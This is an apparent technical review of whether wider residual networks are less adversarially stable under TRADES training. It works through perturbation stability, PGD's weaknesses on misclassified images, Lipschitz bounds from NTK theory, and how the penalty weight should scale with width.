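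In the small ImageNet test, doubling the width lowered stability from 72.29% to 70.10%, but robust accuracy divided by natural accuracy rose from 72.0% to 77.5%. This calculation assumes that both accuracies use the top-5 rule, which Wu and colleagues state only for natural accuracy.

Conditional stability isn't a perfectly fair measure either, because each network is scored on a different set of images. The images that only a wide network gets right are probably harder ones, near a decision boundary and easy to push across. This would lower the wide network's score even if it were more stable on every image that both get right. Comparing the networks on those shared images would show which is more stable, but that requires results for individual images, not just averages.

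### What PGD does to an image that is already wrong

The high survival rate of wrong predictions may come partly from the attack. PGD normally raises the cross-entropy loss for the true label y. If z_j is the network's score for class j and p_j the corresponding probability, the gradient of that loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j} = p_j \;\; \text{for } j \neq y$$

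Suppose the network gives a picture of a cat a probability of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for deer. The gradient is −0.8 for the cat score, +0.7 for dog and +0.1 for deer. The attack therefore pushes the cat score down and the dog score up, which strengthens the existing mistake. The answer may still change, for example if the altered pixels happen to raise the deer score above the dog score, but the attack isn't designed to cause that.

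A proper test of stability would raise the loss for the label the network predicted, here dog. For a correctly classified image the two attacks are identical, so the choice of label doesn't affect robust accuracy or conditional stability. Wu and colleagues describe a standard 20-step PGD attack but don't say which label it uses on misclassified images. The survival rates suggest it used the true label. Networks are usually less confident in their mistakes than in their correct answers, so one would expect wrong predictions to be easier to change, not harder.

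How much this matters depends on how many wrong predictions a better attack would leave unchanged. Call that share s and assume it is the same for both networks. For TRADES at λ = 6, stability would then be

$$47.81 + 23.74\,s \;\; \text{(WRN-34-1)} \qquad 54.18 + 15.10\,s \;\; \text{(WRN-34-10)}$$

in percentage points, where 23.74 and 15.10 are the shares of images that each network misclassifies. The two are equal at s ≈ 0.74. If wrong predictions were only as hard to change as right ones, s would be about 0.63 and the wider network would be the more stable. For standard adversarial training at λ = 1, the crossover is at about 0.26, so the fall there would probably survive a better attack.

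### Results under stronger and different attacks

PGD can also fail on images that start out correct. Wu and colleagues ran C&W, FAB and Square Attack on their TRADES networks too. Dividing those scores by the natural accuracies in the main table gives conditional stability at λ = 6 under each attack:

| Attack | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 62.8% | 64.5% | 63.9% |
| C&W | 58.9% | 62.9% | 63.6% |
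| FAB | 58.1% | 61.7% | 62.0% |
| Square | 64.6% | 67.3% | 67.9% |

At this λ, the drop from widen factor 5 to 10 appears only under PGD. Under the other three attacks, conditional stability rose with each increase in width, although the rise from 5 to 10 is too small to distinguish from variation between runs. PGD seems to have overestimated the robustness of the narrower networks. Robust accuracy was lower under C&W than under PGD by 2.97 points for WRN-34-1, 1.36 for WRN-34-5 and 0.21 for WRN-34-10.

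A weak attack can also make a large network look more stable than it is, and by much more. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16 with MART and extra unlabelled photographs. It kept 71.08% accuracy under 20-step PGD, but only 60.63% under their stronger mixture of attacks. They attribute such gaps to gradient masking, in which the gradients near an image fail to guide the attack to a successful change that exists within the bound. PGD alone would overestimate the network's stability by about ten points, because every image it failed to break would count as stable. That error is larger than the biggest difference in stability between widen factors 1 and 10 in Wu and colleagues' table, which is 7.6 points.

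PGD would also have exaggerated the benefit of size. A smaller MART network, a WRN-28-10 that Gowal and colleagues trained with extra photographs, scored 58.25% under the strong attacks, only 2.4 points behind the much larger network.

The masking probably came from the training method as well as network size. In the same study, a WRN-28-10 and a WRN-70-16 trained with TRADES each lost 1.28 points when the attack changed from 40-step PGD to AutoAttack. The larger network also had higher conditional stability under AutoAttack (72.3% against 70.2%), although it is deeper as well as wider.

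Changing the training attack can produce masking even when network size stays the same. Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 alone with standard adversarial training. The usual training attack increases cross-entropy, but for one network they used an attack that increases the margin loss, which is the highest wrong score minus the correct one. That network was more accurate than the usual one under a 40-step PGD attack with the margin loss (54.72% against 53.87%) but less accurate under the stronger attacks (48.79% against 50.80%). A comparison of stability across widths therefore needs a strong attack at every width, even if all the networks share a training recipe.

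### An average-case measure of stability

Later work has also measured stability by width, but with a different definition. In 2022, Zhu, Liu and colleagues, in *Robustness in deep learning*, defined perturbation stability as the average size of the change in a network's output when the input moves in a random direction:

$$P(f,\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\hat{x},W}\,\big\| \nabla_x f(x;W)^{\top}(x-\hat{x}) \big\|_2$$

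Here x̂ is a random point within an ℓ2 distance ε of the image x, W is the network's weights, and the gradient approximates the change in output. A larger P means a less stable network, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' scale. The formula does not use the labels, and Zhu and colleagues say their measure can exclude the influence of the network's learning capacity.

Experiments on MNIST used fully connected networks with 16 to 16,384 units per layer and five depths between two and ten layers. When the weights barely moved from their random starting values, which theorists call lazy training, stability at every depth first worsened with width and then improved. When the weights of two-layer networks moved a lot, stability improved steadily with width.

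These results show that instability need not grow with width, but they are weak evidence about adversarially trained networks. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary training and random changes to the input. A random change to an image with 784 pixels typically moves the output only a few per cent as much as the worst change of the same length. Doubling every score also doubles P without changing any prediction, so a network can look stable just because its outputs are small.

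### Wu and colleagues' best reply

Wu and colleagues introduced perturbation stability to show whether a training method improves natural accuracy, stability or both. On that reading, they count wrong predictions deliberately. They do not claim that a stable network is a good one, since a network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable. The objection applies to their stronger statement that wider models are more vulnerable, because wider models may score as less stable only because they make fewer mistakes that the attack would leave unchanged.

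The TRADES penalty was higher in Wu and colleagues' wider networks, which is evidence of lower stability that doesn't depend on labels. But the penalty also depends on a network's confidence. Suppose an attack moves a two-class network from a score gap of 2 to a gap of 0, so that its probability for the first class drops from 0.88 to 0.50. The divergence is 0.43. If all the scores are halved, the network makes the same decision on every image, but the same attack moves the probability from 0.73 to 0.50 and the divergence is only 0.12. A narrow network that fits its training images poorly is likely to be less confident, which would lower its penalty without making its predictions harder to overturn. The local Lipschitz constants that Wu and colleagues measured also grew with width, but they have the same weakness because they depend on the scale of the loss.

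Wu and colleagues' best evidence is the comparison between widen factors 5 and 10, where the number of mistakes hardly changes. With standard adversarial training at λ = 1, natural accuracy is 85.82% at widen factor 5 and 85.62% at 10, so higher accuracy can't explain the wider network's lower stability. Stability fell by 0.61 points and conditional stability by 0.7, and conditional stability fell by about two points at λ = 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75. With TRADES, the fall in conditional stability vanished under C&W, FAB and Square Attack at λ = 6 and λ = 18. At λ = 12 it was between 0.2 and 0.7 points, smaller than under PGD. They did not report those attacks for the networks they trained with the general loss, so the decline that looks most convincing under PGD has not been tested with a second attack.

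## Does theory explain a link between width and instability?

Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect wider networks to be less stable. The steepest slope of the loss near an image limits how fast the loss can rise under attack, and they prove an upper limit on that slope that grows with the square root of the width. The proof is standard for very wide networks, but a rising upper limit doesn't show that the slope itself rises, and a calculation for randomly initialised networks suggests that it need not.

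### From the slope of the loss to the penalty

The local Lipschitz constant, K, is the steepest rate at which the loss changes anywhere in the region the attacker can reach. An attack that moves the image by at most ε can therefore raise the loss by at most ε times K:

$$\max_{\hat{x}} \big[L(\hat{x},y) - L(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \epsilon K, \qquad K = \max_{\hat{x}} \|\nabla_x L(\hat{x},y)\|$$

The left-hand side is the penalty in the general loss. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the gradient's size is the sum of its absolute values over all colour values, and under an ℓ2 bound it is the gradient's ordinary length. If the gradient is 0.01 for each of a CIFAR image's 3,072 colour values, the sum is 30.7. Changing each colour value by up to 8/255 can raise the loss by at most 0.96, unless the loss is steeper elsewhere in the region.

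A small K therefore guarantees a small penalty, but a large K does not guarantee a large one, because the loss may be steep at one point yet flat along every path the attacker could use.

The penalty also doesn't measure whether the prediction changes, which depends on the network's margin as well as its slope. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) show this with a two-class network that classifies by the sign of a score g. If the score changes at a rate of at most K (its Lipschitz constant), the attacker has to move the image by at least |g|/K to flip the sign. A network with a score of 2 and K = 10 is safe up to a distance of 0.2, while one with a score of 8 and K = 20 is safe up to 0.4, even though its K is twice as large. Rescaling the scores changes K but not the predictions, so von Berg and colleagues consider K uninformative by itself.

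### Lemma 4.2 and networks whose weights barely move

Wu and colleagues connect K to width with a result they call Lemma 4.2. It concerns a fully connected ReLU network with H layers of m units each and a single output. With high probability over the random starting weights, the lemma bounds the length of the input gradient everywhere within an ℓ2 distance ε of a given input:

$$\|\nabla L(f(x'),y)\|_2 = O\big(\sqrt{mH}\big)$$

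The O means "at most a constant times", and the constant doesn't depend on m or H. If the width grows a hundredfold, this bound rises tenfold.

The proof uses the theory of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes networks so wide that training barely moves their weights. The output of such a network is the sum of many small contributions, so tiny changes to all the weights are together enough to fit the data. For changes that small, the output depends almost linearly on the weights, so training behaves like fitting a linear model whose features are fixed by the random starting weights.

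Wu and colleagues take this setting from Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Training leaves the first and last layers at their starting values. After each update, it pulls every other weight matrix back to within a distance R/√m of its starting value, for a fixed R. An m × m matrix of starting weights with variance 2/m, treated as one long vector, has a length of about √(2m). With R = 1 and 10,000 units per layer, training can therefore change a matrix by only about 0.007% of its starting length.

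The proof begins by writing the ReLU network as a product of matrices. Near any given input, each layer of ReLUs acts as a diagonal matrix D, with ones for the values it passes on and zeros for those it blocks:

$$f(x) = a^{\top} D_H W_H \cdots D_1 W_1\, x$$

The gradient with respect to x is everything to the left of x. Because the loss has a bounded slope with respect to the output, only the length of this product matters. Wu and colleagues split it into two parts:

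- At the starting weights and the original input, the length is at most of order √(mH). The m output weights in a have a combined length of about √m, and the remaining matrices can stretch that by at most a factor of order √H.
- Moving the weights and the input changes the product by at most order (R/√m + ε)^(1/3) · H² · √(m log m).

The lemma requires R/√m + ε to be at most c/(H⁶(log m)³) for some small constant c. This makes the second part smaller than the first, so the total stays of order √(mH).

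### At random weights, the width cancels out

The first part is a worst case, and the starting weights of Gao and colleagues make it possible to calculate the typical case. Their network begins with a matrix A that turns d input values into m numbers. Then come H square layers and the output vector a. The entries of A and of the square matrices have variance 2/m, and those of a have variance 1. The gradient comes from multiplying these pieces together, starting at the output:

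- The vector a has m entries with an average square of 1, so its squared length is m on average.
- In each layer, the ReLUs block about half the units, which halves the squared length. The weight matrix then doubles it, because it has m columns and a variance of 2/m. The squared length stays at m through all H layers.
- The matrix A has only d columns, so it multiplies the squared length by 2d/m.

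$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2 \;=\; m \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\right)^{H} \times \frac{2d}{m} \;=\; 2d$$

The result does not depend on m or H. For a CIFAR image, which has 3,072 values, the typical slope is √6,144, or about 78, whether the layers have ten thousand units or a million. Wu and colleagues define the network with a ReLU directly after the first matrix, which changes 2d to d, but the result still does not depend on width.

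The √m in the lemma is the approximate length of the signal that arrives at A, the last step. The bound allows for A passing on that full length, which would happen only if the signal lay entirely within the d directions that A can pass on. A random signal with m components has only about d/m of its squared length in those directions. The lemma is therefore correct, but at random weights its bound is too high by a factor that grows with width.

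Gao and colleagues also study a two-layer network, which is an even clearer case. They initialize it with pairs of identical units whose output weights have opposite signs, so the initial output is zero for every input, and the initial input gradient is zero at every width.

Training could still make wide networks steeper. If no ReLU switches on or off, the movement of the weights changes the gradient only by an amount of order R, because a change of at most R/√m in a layer is multiplied by a signal of length about √m. Gao and colleagues argue that an R that doesn't depend on m is enough to fit attacked training images. But some ReLUs do switch as the image and the weights move, and the proof's bound on the effect of this switching grows almost as fast as √m. The calculation therefore doesn't settle how steep a trained network is at the worst point near an image.

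### The distance to a wide residual network

The lemma applies to networks very unlike those in the experiments. With c and R set to 1 and five layers, its condition holds only if each layer has more than 10¹⁸ units and the attack is shorter than a billionth of the input's length. The true constants are unknown, so these figures only illustrate the scale. By comparison, the last group of a WRN-34-10 has 640 channels, and an attack that shifts every colour value by 8/255 is at least 3% as long as the image.

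The architectures differ too. A wide residual network has convolutional layers, shortcut connections, batch normalisation and, for CIFAR-10, ten outputs. All its layers are trained, and its weights move far from their starting values.

Neither the penalty weight λ nor the training loss appears in the lemma, because the bound covers every set of weights within the permitted distance of their starting values, including those that ordinary training would find. Wu and colleagues conclude from the lemma that "with the same value of λ, larger network width naturally leads to worse perturbation ...", but a bound that is the same for every λ can't show how width and λ interact. Their advice to raise λ for wide networks is based on their experiments.

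### Huang and colleagues' bound depends on the size of the weights

Huang and colleagues derive a different upper bound, which lets each layer have its own width. For a network with independent Gaussian weights, where layer j has h_j units and weights with standard deviation σ_j, the expected Lipschitz constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \left(\sqrt{h_{j-1}} + \sqrt{h_j}\right)\sigma_j$$

If the standard deviations stay fixed, doubling every width multiplies the bound by √2 per layer, or by 32 over ten layers. But Gao and colleagues use starting weights that shrink as the network widens. With a variance of 2/h, each layer between two hidden layers of equal width contributes a factor of 2√2, about 2.83, regardless of width.

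The version for convolutional layers behaves the same way. With 3-by-3 filters on a 32-by-32 grid and a variance of two divided by the number of incoming connections, it gives a factor of about 29 per layer, regardless of the number of channels. A bound that grows by this factor at every layer is also far too loose to compare real networks.

This bound links width to steepness only if the weights of a wider trained network stay about as large as those of a narrow one. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, lowers the bound, and Huang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why weight decay matters so much in adversarial training. Trained weights are also not independent random draws, so the bound describes networks better before training than after it.

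### Measured slopes do rise with width

The best evidence that wider networks are steeper comes from measurements of adversarially trained ones. Wu and colleagues tracked the loss gradient while training wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. Finding the steepest point near every image would take too much computation, so they summed the absolute gradient values at each of the attack's ten steps and kept the largest sum. Wider networks generally had larger values.

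This roughly confirms the direction of the claim for real networks. Ten points on the attacker's path are a small sample of the region, and the slope, like the TRADES penalty, depends on the network's confidence. The lemma is about the gradient's Euclidean length, while the measurement sums the absolute values of its entries. Wu and colleagues describe the order of the curves but don't test whether the slope grows as √m.

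Huang and colleagues measured the slope of the class scores instead, on networks with standard adversarial training. For each test image, they used 20-step PGD to find an altered version, then divided the total change in the scores by the largest change in any colour value, and averaged the results:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x'_i} \frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x'_i)\|_1}{\|x_i-x'_i\|_\infty}$$

Narrowing the last stage lowered this slope and raised perturbation stability. Shrinking all three stages of the 10-10-4 network to a quarter of their width lowered the slope sharply and improved stability, but reduced natural accuracy.

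The slope rose with width in that scaling experiment, but the wider networks kept about the same share of their correct predictions. The experiment's accuracies give a conditional stability of 63.1% for the narrowest network and 62.8% for the widest, which is eight times as wide. The three sizes in between ranged from 63.1% to 64.1%. This could happen if the score margins grew along with the slope.

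The measurements also do not always match the layer-by-layer theory. Narrowing the first stage lowered the slope of that stage's own blocks but not that of the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered both slopes, yet natural accuracy, stability and robust accuracy did not improve. The blocks in the first two stages of WRN-34-R have higher slopes than those of WRN-34-12, but the slope of the whole network is lower. Huang and colleagues attribute these mismatches to their theory considering only neighbouring layers, and suspect that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output.

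### In the same theory, adversarial training works better with width

The core of the proof of Lemma 4.2 comes from lemmas by Gao and colleagues, who used them to argue that adversarial training needs wide networks. Their main theorem covers deep ReLU networks trained on attacked images. If the width is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and of order d², training finds weights whose loss under the training attack is within τ of the best worst-case loss near the starting point. For CIFAR images, d² alone is about 9.4 million units per layer. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, a width of order R⁴/τ² is enough, and training doesn't need to pull the weights back toward their starting point. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020) removes that step for ReLU networks too.

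They also show that a robust solution exists near the starting weights if the network is wide enough, assuming that the kernel model can fit the attacked data. Together, the two results imply that adversarial training can make the average loss on attacked training images arbitrarily small. The penalty on those images must then be small too, because an attack cannot raise the loss by more than the attacked loss itself. This is in tension with how Wu and colleagues interpret Lemma 4.2, since the network's actual response to the attack can shrink with width while the upper bound on its slope rises.

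The guarantee applies only to the training images and to the attack used in training, and the required widths may grow exponentially with the number of input values. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that larger capacity helps robust training much more than it helps robustness on new images.

Their second argument for size concerns capacity. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible combination of two labels. A family that can fit any labelling of n separated points needs a VC dimension of at least n, and for some networks a VC dimension of order n log n is enough. If the classifier must also give the same label throughout a small ball around each point, the VC dimension must be at least of order n × d, where d is the input dimension. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, n log n is about 540,000 and n ×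 d is about 154 million.

This is a precise form of the capacity argument that Mądry and colleagues made with pictures, and like theirs it doesn't favour width over depth. It also measures the ability to fit arbitrary labels, but real labels aren't arbitrary, since images of cats resemble one another. Ignoring constants, the theorem doesn't even rule out a WRN-28-4, because the usual upper estimate of its VC dimension (layers × parameters × the logarithm of the parameters) is above two billion.

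### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's universal law of robustness (2021) also favours size, and it covers any method of training. It applies to models that fit noisy training data more closely than the noise should allow, and it implies that such a model can be smooth only if it has far more parameters than the data alone would require. von Berg and colleagues extend the law to classifiers. They measure stability as the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest error that any classifier in its family can achieve on new data, then in high dimensions its stability S is limited by the number of parameters p:

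$$S \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{p}{n\,d}}$$

Doubling the width quadruples the parameters, which doubles this limit. High stability therefore needs about n × d parameters, or 154 million for CIFAR-10 if d is the full 3,072. The number could be much lower, because natural images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

Like Lemma 4.2, this law gives only an upper limit, and it points in the opposite direction. Small networks that fit noisy data too closely cannot be very stable, but large ones may or may not be. The law also assumes that smooth functions of the data rarely stray far from their average, a property called isoperimetry that no one has verified for photographs. Networks whose adversarial training stops early still misclassify some training images, so the limit may not apply to them.

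von Berg and colleagues then trained fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 units per layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10. All had ordinary training, continued until they classified at least 99% of the training images correctly. To estimate stability, they enlarged an attack in steps until the prediction changed. Stability rose with width in both types of network and levelled off in the largest. One narrow network never reached 99%, so they left it out.

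Their measure, like that of Wu and colleagues, counts wrong predictions as well as right ones, but it shows the opposite trend with width. The difference probably comes from the training. An ordinary network can use extra capacity to fit the same images more smoothly, while the networks in the TRADES experiments differed greatly in how well they fitted the data. The fully connected networks also reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the result is weak evidence about a WRN-34-10 under an 8/255 attack.

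### Starting weights and training time matter as well

In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues (2022), the effect of width depended on how far training moved the weights from their random start. A kernel result on ordinary training shows that the length of training matters too. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, study networks that predict a number instead of a class, and define adversarial risk as the expected worst squared error within a distance r of the input. If the true function has smoothness s, no method can guarantee a risk that shrinks faster, as the number n of noisy examples grows, than

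$$r^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-\frac{2s}{2s+d}}$$

The first term comes from the attack, and more data can't remove it. The second falls as the number of examples grows. Hou and colleagues prove that a wide enough network reaches this rate with ordinary training if training stops at the right time. If training continues until the network fits every noisy example, the risk grows without limit as examples are added, unless the attack radius shrinks quickly.

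Their analysis also weakens the case for a √m slope. As the width increases, the network's predictions approach those of a fixed kernel model, at every input and every stage of training. The most an attack can change the output therefore approaches that model's value, which doesn't depend on m. The proof assumes a squared loss and starting weights that make the initial output zero, so it doesn't cover TRADES. But it applies to the same kind of very wide network as Lemma 4.2.

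In one of their experiments, a network with a single hidden layer of 100,000 units learned from ten noisy points. Its adversarial risk fell and then rose during training. The network's width stayed the same, but the function it learned changed from a smooth curve to one with sharp spikes at the noisy points. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Fu and Wang that does concern adversarial training. It found that robust overfitting eventually occurs in very wide networks too.

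## Must the penalty weight grow with width?

Following the advice to penalise wide networks more heavily takes a lot of compute, because testing each value of λ requires a full run of adversarial training. To save time, Wu and colleagues designed Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), which tunes λ on a thin network, then adjusts it by a simple rule while the wide network trains.

### How Width Adjusted Regularization sets λ

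WAR assumes that the best balance between the two parts of the loss is roughly the same at every width. Wu and colleagues measure this balance as the natural loss divided by the penalty, without λ. They try several values of λ on a thin network, keep the best one, and record its ratio at the end of training as a target, ζ. Their thin network had a widen factor of 0.5, so its three groups had 8, 16 and 32 channels. Its best λ was 6, and ζ was 30.

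The wide network starts with λ = 0. At each training step, the rule compares the current ratio with ζ and moves λ in proportion to the gap:

$$\lambda_t = \max\left(\lambda_{t-1} + \alpha\left(\zeta - \frac{L_{\text{natural}}}{L_{\text{penalty}}}\right),\; 0\right)$$

The step size α is 0.1. In a hypothetical batch with a natural loss of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.03, the ratio is 20. With ζ = 30, λ rises by 0.1 × (30 − 20) = 1, for example from 6 to 7. The larger λ reduces the penalty in later steps, so the ratio rises back towards 30. If the ratio were 35, λ would fall by 0.5.

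The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which could easily happen early in training. A network that has learned almost nothing might have a natural loss of 2.3 and a penalty of 0.001, a ratio of 2,300. Without the maximum, the rule would subtract 227 from λ.

At the same λ, a wide network has a lower natural loss and a higher penalty than a thin one. Its ratio of natural loss to penalty is therefore below the target ζ, and the rule raises λ. λ settles only when the ratio averages very close to ζ. With batches of 128 images, an epoch has 391 steps, so an average gap of 1 between the ratio and ζ would move λ by 39 in one epoch.

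The rule keeps the ratio of the natural loss to the unweighted penalty fixed, so the weighted penalty makes up a larger part of the loss as λ grows. At a ratio of 30, the weighted penalty is 20% of the natural loss when λ = 6 and 55% when λ = 16.43, the value WAR reached for WRN-34-10.

### What the method saves

Wu and colleagues compared WAR with a manual search over six values of λ from 6 to 21, using TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 20-step PGD for testing:

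| Network | λ, manual | λ, WAR | Robust accuracy, manual | Robust accuracy, WAR | GPU hours, manual | GPU hours, WAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 9 | 9.12 | 48.01% | 48.06% | 72 | 30 |
| WRN-34-5 | 12 | 14.37 | 55.61% | 55.62% | 120 | 38 |
| WRN-34-10 | 18 | 16.43 | 56.43% | 56.46% | 192 | 50 |

One training run of WRN-34-10 took 32 hours on a V100 graphics card, so six runs took 192 hours. WAR took 50 hours in total, with 18 to tune the thin network and 32 to train the wide one. The tuning is done only once, so a second wide network would add only its own training time.

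The almost exact match in accuracy is weak evidence for the rule because many values of λ work about equally well. Training WRN-34-10 once at λ = 12 would have taken 32 hours and given 55.98%, less than half a point below the best. The table shows that WAR avoids values of λ that are far too low, but not that it can find the best one. The assumption that the best ratio is constant also has no derivation, and is supported only by results at these three widths, at one depth and on one dataset.

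### The best λ under each attack

The manual search found that the best λ rose with width, but it used only PGD. Wu and colleagues also tested λ = 6, 12 and 18 with C&W, FAB and Square Attack. Under all four attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best of the three was 6 for WRN-34-1, 12 for WRN-34-5 and 18 for WRN-34-10. This table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, when λ goes from 6 to 18:

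| Dataset | Network | PGD | C&W | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-1 | −1.00 | −1.47 | −1.31 | −3.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-5 | +0.71 | −0.50 | +0.05 | −0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | +2.06 | +0.55 | +1.38 | +0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-1 | −0.29 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-5 | +0.65 | +0.41 | +0.93 | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | +2.50 | +1.85 | +1.78 | +1.57 |

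In every column, the change becomes more favourable as the network widens. This is good evidence for the direction of Wu and colleagues' claim when training uses only the original images. The columns are not independent tests, though, because the four attacks in each row target the same pair of networks.

The size of the benefit is less certain. On CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 gained only about half a point under C&W and Square Attack, which is close to the 0.39-point spread between its training runs at λ = 6 in the main experiment. The repeats in this test restarted the attack without retraining the network, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

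The gains on CIFAR-100 were at least 1.57 points under every attack. A heavy penalty may partly make up for that dataset having few images per class.

The wide DenseNet adds little evidence that λ must grow with width, since λ = 12 beat λ = 6 by no more than 0.36 points under any of the four attacks.

### AutoAttack and weight perturbation

Under AutoAttack, the WAR-trained WRN-34-10 of Wu and colleagues had 54.73% accuracy, compared with 53.08% for the published TRADES network, which used a different learning-rate schedule. Training a network with λ = 6 on the WAR network's schedule would show how much of the 1.65-point lead comes from λ.

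The FAB results are a rough substitute. FAB is one of AutoAttack's four parts, so with matching settings, a network should do no better against AutoAttack than against FAB alone. Wu and colleagues' WRN-34-10 at λ = 6, trained with the new schedule, scored 52.68% against FAB. The published network's 53.08% is for the slightly smaller bound of 0.031. If it lost as much as the WAR network did when the bound rose to 8/255, it would score about 52.6%. So the schedule probably explains little of the lead, although this compares only single networks.

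Extra data seems to shrink the benefit. With 500,000 unlabelled photographs, a WAR-trained WRN-28-10 reached 60.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.49 points above Carmon and colleagues' network (59.53%). A WAR-trained WRN-28-20 reached 61.84%, but there is no matching WRN-28-20 with a lighter penalty to compare it with.

The training method also changes the best λ. With adversarial weight perturbation, the best value for WRN-34-10 was 12, which beat λ = 6 by only 0.33 points under PGD. At λ = 6, this method had a perturbation stability of 73.95%, higher than plain TRADES reached at λ = 21 (72.11%), and its natural accuracy was nearly the same as that of plain TRADES at λ = 6. Perturbing the weights thus provided much of the stability that would otherwise require a heavier penalty. Wu and colleagues tested this method at only one width, so the result doesn't show whether its best λ grows with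 width.

### The weights that large models use

Researchers who train the largest networks have mostly not followed the advice to raise λ with width. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses a TRADES weight of 5 for both WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 on both CIFAR datasets. It varies the weight by dataset instead, using 6 for SVHN and 8 for TinyImageNet. Bartoldson and colleagues adopted the weight of 5 for all eight networks in their scaling laws, although the largest has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest.

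| Work | Networks | Additional training images | TRADES weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | WRN-34-10 | None | 6 |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10, WRN-70-16 | 1 to 50 million generated | 5 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WRN-28-4 to WRN-82-16 | 5 to 100 million generated | 5 |
| *A Guide to Robust Generalization* | 5 to 90 million parameters, pretrained | None | 1 |

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* fixes the TRADES penalty weight at 1 so that TRADES doesn't gain an unfair advantage over standard adversarial training, which has no weight to tune. This makes the two losses easier to compare, but it keeps the penalty far below its usual level for every size of network.

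Networks trained with such low weights can also seem more robust than they are. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) describes runs in which PGD greatly overstates robustness. On CIFAR-100, this happened in all ten runs at a weight of 1, in seven of ten at 3 and in none at 6. In another set of runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD was almost the same at weights of 1 and 6 (28.8% and 29.4%), but accuracy under AutoAttack was 4.8% and 24.4%. Tuning the weight with PGD alone would have missed most of this difference.

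### Sweeps with generated images

Wang and colleagues chose their penalty weight by training a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images at seven values of the weight. They then used the best one for WRN-70-16 as well, which is the practice that Wu and colleagues criticise, although WRN-28-10 is already fairly wide.

*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (Pang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar sweep on the same architecture. The researchers argue that the usual loss smooths a network too much, because it trains the network to give the same probabilities for every altered version of an image, even where the true probabilities would differ. So they replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the two sets of probabilities.

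| TRADES weight | Natural accuracy, Wang and colleagues | AutoAttack, Wang and colleagues | Natural accuracy, Pang and colleagues | AutoAttack, Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46% | 62.32% | 89.28% | 60.13% |
| 3 | 91.83% | 63.03% | 88.60% | 60.89% |
| 4 | 91.30% | 63.11% | 87.89% | 61.11% |
| 5 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 87.19% | 61.05% |
| 6 | 90.77% | 63.23% | 86.64% | 60.78% |
| 7 | 90.39% | 63.29% | – | – |
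| 8 | 90.25% | 63.19% | – | – |

In Wang and colleagues' sweep, AutoAttack accuracy varied by only 0.24 points between weights of 4 and 8. Five repeated runs at a weight of 5 had a spread of 0.12 points, so the peak at 5 is barely distinguishable from its neighbours. Natural accuracy fell by about a point over the same range, which is a good reason to choose a lower weight. Wu and colleagues' best value for WRN-34-10 was 18, well above the sweep's maximum of 8, but nothing in the sweep suggests that accuracy would rise again at higher weights.

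The weights in the two sweeps are on different scales. In the earlier example, where an attack moves a network's probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.31 and the squared error is 0.18. For that picture, a weight of 4 on the squared error therefore adds as much to the loss as a weight of about 2.3 on the divergence.

Among studies using generated data, Pang and colleagues also come closest to tuning the weight separately for each network size. They trained both WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 with weights of 3 and 4. On CIFAR-10, the heavier weight added 0.47 points of AutoAttack accuracy to the smaller network and 0.39 to the larger one. On CIFAR-100, it added 0.32 and 0.60. If larger networks needed a heavier penalty, the larger network should have gained more on both datasets, but it did so only on CIFAR-100. However, 3 and 4 are too close together to locate the best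 weight for either network, and WRN-70-16 is deeper as well as wider. Repeated runs of the smaller network at one weight also varied by up to 0.27 points, which is more than the 0.08-point difference between the two networks' gains on CIFAR-10 and nearly as much as the 0.28-point difference on CIFAR-100.

One explanation for the flat sweeps is that extra images provide some of the benefit of a heavy penalty. Without generated images, the AutoAttack accuracy of Wang and colleagues' WRN-28-10 fell from 54.37% at its best epoch to 45.29% at the end of training. With a million generated images, it didn't fall. Wu and colleagues blame robust overfitting mainly on declining stability, so preventing overfitting may leave less instability for λ to correct.

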